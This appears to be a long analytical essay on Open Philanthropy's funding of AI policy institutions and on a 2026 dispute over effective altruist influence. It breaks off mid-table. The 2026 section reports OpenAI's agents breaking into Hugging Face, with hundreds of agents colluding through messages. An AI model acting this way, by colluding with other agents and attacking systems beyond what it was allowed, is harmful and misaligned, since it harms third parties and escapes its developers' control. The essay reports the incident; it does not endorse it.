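In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises officials on how new technologies affect security. According to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, it was the largest AI policy centre in the United States.

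Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication. It thought national security officials too often confused having better technology with being safe. A country that is ahead in AI can still suffer a serious accident or enter a crisis in which each side is tempted to strike first. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed officials would take such dangers into account.

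Most of the founders it named had backgrounds in government, the law or universities. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Jamie Baker had been a judge on the military's court of appeals. Only Helen Toner, later a director of OpenAI, had worked for Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts. It worried that nobody yet understood advanced AI well enough to give useful advice, and that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to the subject and bringing about regulation too early. These doubts count against the later accusation that Open Philanthropy was simply paying for regulation, although its opinion may have changed as AI advanced.

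Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million over three years, after adding $8 million in January. CSET gives the August grant as $42 million. Either figure brings Open Philanthropy's total support for CSET above $100 million.

CSET depends on funders outside the university, so it could hardly have grown to this size without Open Philanthropy. Its other donors may give much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024. Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant was worth about $13 million a year, about 47 times as much.

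### How Horizon placed its fellows

Remco Zwetsloot helped to launch CSET and to recruit its staff. He found that people who understood AI often had no experience of policy, which made them risky to hire, and that there were few programmes where they could get it. Open Philanthropy agreed to run a trial fellowship with him in charge and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. The programme then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with more of Open Philanthropy's money. Zwetsloot described how it worked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

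1. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, learning how Washington works and how to write for policymakers.
2. They talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it.
3. Horizon pays them while they work full-time for the host for one or two years.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay much more, because he was looking for people who would later accept a government salary. The host decides what a fellow works on. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot called its relationship with Open Philanthropy "really hands-off".

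These rules prevent a donor from giving fellows orders, but a donor who cares about catastrophic risk may not need to. If most of the AI experts who apply already share that concern, the hosts will get staff who share it. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work suggest that their interests are broader. One fellow helped run a government programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks, and others checked AI tools for fairness or worked on technology infrastructure in Africa. But Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, so comparing fellows' opinions with those of colleagues in the same offices would be better evidence.

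Matheny's seat on Horizon's board created a more specific conflict of interest, since RAND was one of the hosts that received its fellows.

Horizon's funders have also become harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists nearly $11 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so these records do not show who originally gave the money.

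### Politico's report on the fellows

In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI with the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that were helping to write AI rules.

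Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network that was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Many also saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement. On the point about companies, Zwetsloot said that some former employees are among their sharper critics because of what they saw there. More generally, he argued that the government needs its own experts so that it doesn't have to rely on companies. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for funding CSET.

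Lazzaro accuses Open Philanthropy of using influence "covertly", which seems too strong. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, and Horizon's website introduced its fellows. But a voter who wrote to a senator about AI would have had no reason to suspect that a private donor was paying the adviser who read the letter.

The report shows that the fellows were close to important decisions, but, at least in Lazzaro's summary, it does not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any senator whose mind a fellow changed. Schumer's colleagues may have accepted AI fellows because they were already interested in AI.

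### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, including $10.5 million that October for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used it for a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China, and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million on the same terms, according to its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*.

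Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated CSET's founding grant, recommended both gifts. In 2023 he was also a director of Anthropic, and Matheny was one of the trustees who could choose some of its directors. Each man had a duty to a company that RAND's advice could affect, though this does not show that the gifts were improper.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The dispute about RAND concerns mainly section 4, on safety and security. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, to develop safety standards for AI. It also required companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable general models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, to report on three things:

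- how they were training and developing the models
- the results of their safety tests
- who held the models' weights and how the company protected them

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model.

That December, Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. Alstott and Matheny had worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Matheny had said a few days before the signing that RAND had helped.

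 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), later described this in a letter to Matheny as an open admission.

A RAND spokesperson said at first that RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but that its researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said that advising policymakers is what RAND does. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he added that his centre had no direct part in the order, and that AI companies had promised the White House they would protect their model weights, months before his team published its report on the subject.

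Cruz argued that RAND played a larger part in the order than it admitted. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. But officials had probably written much of the order by the time of that hearing, which was only six weeks before its release. Alstott may have been repeating in public what he had already advised in private, or he and the officials may both have drawn on proposals that many people were making. Cruz's letter is also partisan, deals mostly with alleged censorship, and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies.

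RAND's own statements establish that its staff helped shape the order. How much they changed is unclear, and only comparing their drafts with earlier and later White House versions could settle it. Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without them. The order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and job losses, which were not the main concerns of RAND's donor.

### The House committee's questions to NIST

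The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out its duties under the order. On 14 December, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director about the institute. Four subcommittee leaders also signed the letter, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. The signatories objected that NIST had been too secretive and had not announced a competition for the research grants it planned to make. RAND was one possible recipient of the grants.

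The committee already knew Matheny and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, who were both witnesses at its hearing on AI that June (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The committee's complaint was that public money was going to a think tank without competition, so it would have applied whoever RAND's private donors were. The signatories were not trying to stop the institute's work. In February 2024 two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request for an extra $10 million for the institute, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

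### Paul Christiano's roles

In spring 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had by then worked for or advised almost every kind of body in the field:

| Role | What it let him do | Possible conflict |
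|---|---|---|
| Researcher at OpenAI | lead work on aligning language models | none by itself |
| Adviser to Open Philanthropy | advise on AI grants | it gave his employer $30 million |
| Founder of the Alignment Research Center | start independent tests of AI models | the tests needed companies' cooperation |
| Anthropic trustee, 2023 | help to choose directors | he was also advising the British government |
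| Adviser to Britain's taskforce, 2023 | advise on testing | his centre's testers were its partners |
| Head of AI safety at the US institute, 2024 | guide the government's work on AI safety | it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic |

The same expertise qualified him for each post, and the testing project he started became METR. As in Britain, the government had very few candidates with such experience and no ties to companies or donors. He gave up his place on Anthropic's trust for the American job, which ended the most obvious conflict of interest, but his former colleagues still worked at companies and nonprofits whose methods the institute might have to judge.

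The reported objections were mostly about his beliefs. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* said staff and scientists were threatening to resign. They feared his links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity, and one source claimed managers had rushed him through the hiring process. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether these sources worked at NIST, and it did not name anyone who planned to leave.

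Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in the order, such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. He also partly sympathized with the reported critics. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and the institute would have to test for dangers that were still hypothetical. That tension is a better reason for concern than Christiano's philosophy, but it would have applied to anyone in the job.

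Raimondo defended her appointees as the best in their fields. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* repeats her defence, but its headline exaggerates the appointee's role, since Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.

### How unusual the funding was

Donors have long paid for American think tanks, which have long helped officials draft policy. RAND also works for the government, including under contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. Lazzaro traces the outside funding of fellows' salaries to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, so that practice also predates Horizon. Companies try to influence the same officials for more obviously selfish reasons. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

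Open Philanthropy's spending was large by that standard. If CSET spread its three-year grant evenly, it had about $13 million for 2023. Adding RAND's $16 million brings the total to $29 million, about two-fifths of what the five companies had spent on lobbying the year before. The companies were lobbying on tax, privacy and other issues that affected them, while most of Open Philanthropy's money was for work on emerging technology and security. The comparison is rough, because some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for teaching and for research that officials may never have used, and companies have other ways of buying influence.

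It was more unusual for one donor to fund so many stages of the same process. A policymaker could read a CSET report, hear evidence from the head of RAND and ask a Horizon fellow for a second opinion without realising that the same couple had helped to fund all three. The three might still disagree, and their staff had varied backgrounds, but they were less independent of one another than they looked.

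The gifts also differed from an ordinary grant for a named project because Matheny, as the think tank's president, could spend them at his discretion. This gave him more freedom from the donor in deciding what to study, and made it more important that the donor had picked someone who shared its concerns. Moskovitz and Tuna also had a financial interest, since they still held Anthropic shares when Biden signed the order. If, as Cruz argued, the order's rules would protect established AI companies from competition, the couple might have profited. Nothing suggests that this was why they funded RAND, whose AI work fits what they had been paying for since 2015.

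### After the order's repeal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025. The following month the institute faced layoffs. Fortune (2025) reported that they might destroy it, because most of its staff were still on probation and so were easier to dismiss. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to help with the institute's work, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. The government renamed the institute later in 2025, as Britain had renamed its own.

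The privately funded bodies were less exposed to the change of president. RAND told Fox News that much of its analysis now concerned parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including tests of AI models, secure data centres and energy. It said Matheny accepted that the new administration might have different views, and that he wanted to help it too. RAND depends on access to officials, so it has good reason to say this whatever Matheny believes.

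In 2026 Horizon was still recruiting, for a class due to begin training in January 2027 and start work that summer, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Horizon's advertisement in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* says every former fellow has gone on to a full-time job in policy or public service or to a graduate programme. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to advise donors, says they all stayed in policy and public service, and doesn't mention graduate programmes. Either way, many of the people who entered Washington through Horizon under Biden probably still work on policy, though not necessarily on AI.

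## The 2026 dispute over effective altruist money and calls to slow AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within two months, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and then the heads of the leading companies, had called for slower AI development. The Trump administration rejected the idea and blamed effective altruism for it. Some of the movement's critics also claimed that its donors had organised the calls.

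### From the break-in to Amodei's essay

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published a chronology of what came next. It is hostile to nearly everyone involved, but most of its dates are easy to check.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in his press release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, later that day. On 28 July 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to slow the "frontier of automated AI development". The phrase refers to AI systems that help build their own successors, the self-improvement that had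 worried Yudkowsky and Tallinn for years. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support.

METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page investigation of the break-in on 26 August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. The thread received more than 170 million views, and 27 members of Congress reposted it.

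Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later. He urged the government and the leading companies to work together to limit the speed of AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

### The administration's response

Trump answered on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". That week the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called it "defective altruism". Gold (2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as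 the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

The administration was already quarreling with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the administration also feared that a slowdown would help China and lower American share prices. Forlini suggests that attacking a little-known movement was a way to discredit worry about AI before Congress could pass laws in response. The movement is easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, three-quarters were white, and the average age was 32.

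The following week a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. Later coverage, including the report in Khaleej Times, calls it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He or she also lists Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls his ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot".

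The remark about a pipeline is partly true, because Open Philanthropy spent years funding the careers of people who work on AI risk. The other phrases distort real positions. Peter Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, which means that a foreigner counts as much as a citizen, not more. Donors who accept this argument give abroad because the same money saves more lives there. Some effective altruists do fund shrimp welfare, but the movement's reasoning doesn't require anyone to prefer a shrimp to a child.

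Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. Such criticism does not seem to have reassured the public, since Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

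### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so it cannot have been a response to the staff letter or to Coxon.

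On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Curi (2026) was the first to report them, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC wants records of safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to send demands to outside organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

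These subjects have little to do with who pays for AI safety. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings, and there is no sign of an official inquiry into Coefficient Giving or Tallinn's fund. But if the FTC asks nonprofits for their correspondence with the companies, it may find evidence about who planned what with whom.

### The claim that donors coordinated the campaign

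The Stanford Review alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. Critics of RAND and the Horizon fellowships had made a similar argument about Washington in 2023. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The groups behind the calls for a slowdown get money from the same donors.
2. Their staff have worked, studied or lived together.
3. They acted within a few weeks of one another.
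4. Therefore, they were carrying out a coordinated plan.

Many of the links that the Review offers as evidence are correct, but some are not:

| The Review's claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| Coefficient is one of Redwood's largest donors | Correct. Coefficient awarded it over $70 million for two years |
| METR began inside Paul Christiano's research centre | Correct |
| Christiano lived with Dario Amodei | Correct. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017 |
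| Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview, which got $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | TIME gives the same sum, but Hedley's job there began in 2024, after Longview's host charities had repaid their FTX money |
| Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | He was one of several founders and does not appear to lead it. Its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin |
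| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked for Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" | Doubtful. Crawford is better known for arguing that technology should advance faster |
| Anthropic donated to Lieu and Obernolte | Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a political committee |

The Review also writes that over 1,200 agents colluded in the break-in, but METR found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Some of the other links are trivial. The Review repeatedly cites EA Forum accounts, which anyone can open, and reports that a founder of Redwood once dated an FTX executive.

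The blogger DataRepublican makes a longer case against the movement, mainly about its motives. The essay includes hardly any funding links, but DataRepublican promised a map of the network for the next day. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists will accept almost any means of reducing the chance of extinction once they have shown that it is above zero. This is a version of the Pascal's mugging objection, which is fair against some longtermist arguments but does not fit Coxon, who wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". DataRepublican also attributes to an effective altruist the claim that each year of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. This may be a misreading, because Greaves and colleagues used that number for everyone who might ever live.

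**Shared donors.** The Review shows less about shared donors than it seems to claim. It discusses four organisations but names donors for only two, Encode and Redwood. Both have received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future of Life Institute. For Guidelight and METR, it relies on people's careers, friendships and political donations.

Even if all four did share a donor, this would be weak evidence of a plan, because so few donors pay for AI safety. Suppose that 80% of the groups in the field get money from either Coefficient or Tallinn. Even without a plan, two groups picked at random would both have one of these donors 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the donors had organised the campaign, both groups would have one of them 100% of the time. Finding the shared donors multiplies the odds of a plan by 100 ÷ 64, or about 1.6, which would raise an initial estimate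 of 20% to about 28%.

The donors also disagree with one another. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI, while Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, prefers measures that do not slow companies down. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of protecting Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Coefficient is trying to slow AI.

**Shared histories.** This premise mostly holds, and people in the movement have little reason to deny it, because donors set out to create these histories. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, another attack from a student publication, describes how the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to work as campus organisers, and quotes a job advertisement seeking people good at building rapport with 18-year-olds. Several members of Harvard's student group went on to work for AI safety organisations,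 including government ones. Students may reasonably dislike being recruited this way. But people who joined the same movement at university and read the same arguments would probably respond to the Hugging Face attack in the same way even if nobody told them to.

**Close timing.** The dates are also roughly right, but the break-in explains most of the timing. Lieu cited it when he introduced his bill, and Coxon cited it when he resigned. The Review leaves out that OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood to investigate, so the investigation could have been part of a plan by effective altruists only if OpenAI had helped them.

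The publicity around Coxon is the Review's best evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, who had earlier worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Another belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*. It seems more likely that somebody had told them to expect the thread than that they found it by chance after reading the interview.

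Coxon, or someone helping him, almost certainly planned the announcement, and somebody obviously organised a letter with 1,300 signatures. Campaigners do this all the time, and the letter disclosed which nonprofits had helped. The Review's much larger charge requires a plan connecting the letter, the investigation, the resignation and Amodei's essay, but the Review offers no message, meeting or grant that connects them. The plan would also have to include Altman, whom two directors with ties to effective altruism had helped to dismiss in 2023, and Musk, who had just lost a lawsuit against Altman.

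A grant made before July for a campaign to slow AI would be better evidence, especially if it funded several of these groups. So would an email in which a donor discussed when Coxon should resign.

### METR's independence

METR matters to both sides because much of what the public knows about the attack comes from its report. If its donors had wanted an alarming report, readers would have reason to distrust it. DataRepublican credits another blogger, Kevin Bass, with tracing the money to METR, but names no donor or sum. The Review bases its case on METR's staff. METR's head, Beth Barnes, founded an effective altruist society at Exeter in 2015. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work for Coefficient and is married to Christiano.

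It is fair to mention Cotra's past, since Coefficient also funds Redwood, the other investigator. But it matters less because most of the main findings concern what the agents did and wrote, not her opinion. OpenAI had the records and a strong reason to object to mistakes that made its agents look worse.

An organisation that investigates AI companies should also avoid taking their money, since it could lose that income by publishing something they disliked. But refusing company money protects an organisation like METR from only one kind of pressure. METR also needs the companies' permission to examine their systems, and its researchers investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. A company can refuse to invite a harsh investigator back, whoever funds the work. Donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees would be a further risk if they went to groups that review Anthropic. On the evidence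 the critics offer, METR's dependence on companies for access is a more serious weakness than its links with effective altruism.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was his AI czar, argues that groups linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for rules that would hold America back. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, accuses the companies of regulatory capture more directly. According to Walker, he thinks they are trying to frighten Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" to keep smaller competitors from catching up.

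Suppose a law makes every developer pay $10 million a year for safety audits. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if the audits found nothing, because the expense would burden smaller competitors more.

The argument is weaker when applied to a slowdown. A limit on the most advanced systems restricts the leading companies first and gives smaller ones time to catch up, unless the government restricts them too. A slowdown would help the leaders most if it kept all the companies in their current order. Its effect depends on how Congress writes the law, and can't be determined from the staff letter or a general call to slow down.

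DataRepublican finds it suspicious that the calls to slow AI came shortly before AI companies planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed its shares two months after Amodei's essay. But Curi and Caputo describe the administration's attacks on Amodei as a worry for the company's investors, so the essay was a risky way to raise the share price. Anthropic may have expected to gain from regulation in the long run and still have believed what it said about the danger.

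The companies have said little in direct reply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Axios's request for comment on the FTC inquiry. Anthropic says it wants "flexible regulation that allows us to reap the benefits" of AI. It has also tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for its model Claude, has said that the movement is "not a theme of the organization". Her statement answers Sacks better than it answers Ferguson, because Ferguson's charge does not depend on any link between Anthropic and effective altruism.

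The companies' rivals have interests too. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been promoting a more cheerful view of AI. They may well believe it, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down.

### Money for the midterm elections

Both sides were spending on elections months before the break-in. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First's main opponent is Leading the Future, a political committee that has billionaire donors and wants lighter regulation.

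| Group | What it wants | Money reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | safety rules for AI | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Leading the Future | lighter regulation | planned to spend $125 million in 2026 |

Leading the Future planned to spend more than six times what Anthropic gave, but the sums are not quite comparable because one is a plan and the other is a single donation to a group that may have other donors. The Stanford Review reports that Public First gets most of its money from Anthropic and provides most of the funding for another committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, to which Adler of Guidelight donated in April.

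This is one of the few documented cases of large sums supporting political action on AI safety in 2026, but the money came from a company, not a philanthropic funder. The case therefore supports Ferguson's suspicion of the companies more than the Review's suspicion of effective altruist donors. Public First is also the kind of nonprofit that American law allows to keep its donors secret. Anthropic's gift is public, but other gifts might not be, so voters who see an advertisement from a committee that Public First funds may not learn who originally paid for it.

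### The movement's defenders

On 20 October, Singer replied to the Defense Department's slogan in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), which Suzi Jamil posted on his newsletter. He wrote that people giving through charity evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,100 a life. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the recent attacks had proved them right.

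The charitable record is a good answer to the memo's claim that the movement doesn't care about people now alive. It doesn't show whether donors coordinated a campaign, a question Singer does not discuss. He gives the movement some credit for the calls to slow AI, writing that effective altruists inspired the leaders of AI companies to make them. Amodei would presumably describe this differently. The attacks support the old warning that AI systems might ignore their makers' wishes, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems would try to kill everyone.

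Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. In the Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, he said that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it should explain them better. He thought it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has long received much more money. That was true in the past but may not last, because Coefficient expects more than half of the $2 billion it gives away in 2026 to go to AI safety.

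Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers this a good thing, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes a plan involving the whole movement implausible, but it would not stop two or three large donors from agreeing on a plan.

### Critics on the left and at The Economist

The administration thinks effective altruists will hold back American technology companies, while critics on the left worry more that the movement serves those companies' owners. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) points out that Thiel and Musk, who are usually on the other side of this dispute, have both funded parts of the movement. It accuses effective altruists of deferring to a chosen elite, excusing concentrated wealth and power, and disregarding what other people want for themselves.

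One of its examples is a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. Malaria nets cost $2 to $5 each, and about 600 save a child's life, so the same money could save between three and eight children a week. A strict effective altruist might conclude that the programme does harm by using up the money. The New Republic finds this repellent. An effective altruist could reply that the children's deaths are real whether or not anyone does the sum, but that does not justify letting a few rich donors decide which group to help.

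The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times calls the administration's attacks "too crude". It praises effective altruists for predicting how fast AI would progress and agrees they have a point about the risks. But it argues that anyone who adds up the interests of billions of people can lose sight of each person's dignity and rights, and cites Lenin as a thinker who believed he knew workers' interests better than they did.

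The Economist is also concerned about power. It says many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think that only they can be trusted with AI. They fear a machine that pursues a single, fatally wrong goal, and The Economist thinks a small group of people could make the same mistake. This objection would apply even if every donor had published every grant and nobody had spoken to Coxon before he resigned.

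## What studies of the field find about its ideas and networks

Several researchers have studied AI safety as a whole by examining its forums, counting its papers or surveying its members, whereas critics of effective altruism in 2026 mostly traced friendships and grants between individuals. The researchers' findings differ a good deal, partly because they disagree about who belongs to the field.

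### How the community passes on its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, (2024) describe people who worry about AI catastrophe as an epistemic community, a network that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They argue that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community. Four activities sustain it: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

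One study begins with an imagined undergraduate who worries about the ethics of computing. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Every step is voluntary, but most of the student's reading comes from people who already agree that AI is extremely dangerous.

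Examples from elsewhere show how each activity could spread beliefs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that a job in the field is not enough for researchers to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. They have to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Career advice can teach newcomers which jobs to admire. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving researchers far more attention than people who start organisations.

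Expecting AGI soon can discourage researchers from writing papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing." But a researcher who stops writing papers for outsiders has fewer chances to hear from them if the forecast is wrong.

Money and students tend to follow fashionable research topics. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

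Prizes show people what the judges want. The forum user jacobjacob praised one prize for "making common knowledge of what kind of work there is demand for". The Future Fund's 2022 prize for arguments about AI risk signalled what work was wanted on a larger scale.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other research communities in depth, so they cannot show that the AI safety community is more closed than most. Physicists also have mailing lists, training schemes and prizes. Having one donor support so many of these activities, as Open Philanthropy has in AI safety, is less common.

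### Two camps that seldom write together

AI ethics researchers study harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about who gets a loan. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often they work with safety researchers, drawing on 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

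They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them separately but only once in the total. If every author belongs to one camp or the other, the percentages imply that 100 collaborations break down roughly like this:

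| Co-authors | Collaborations |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 47 |
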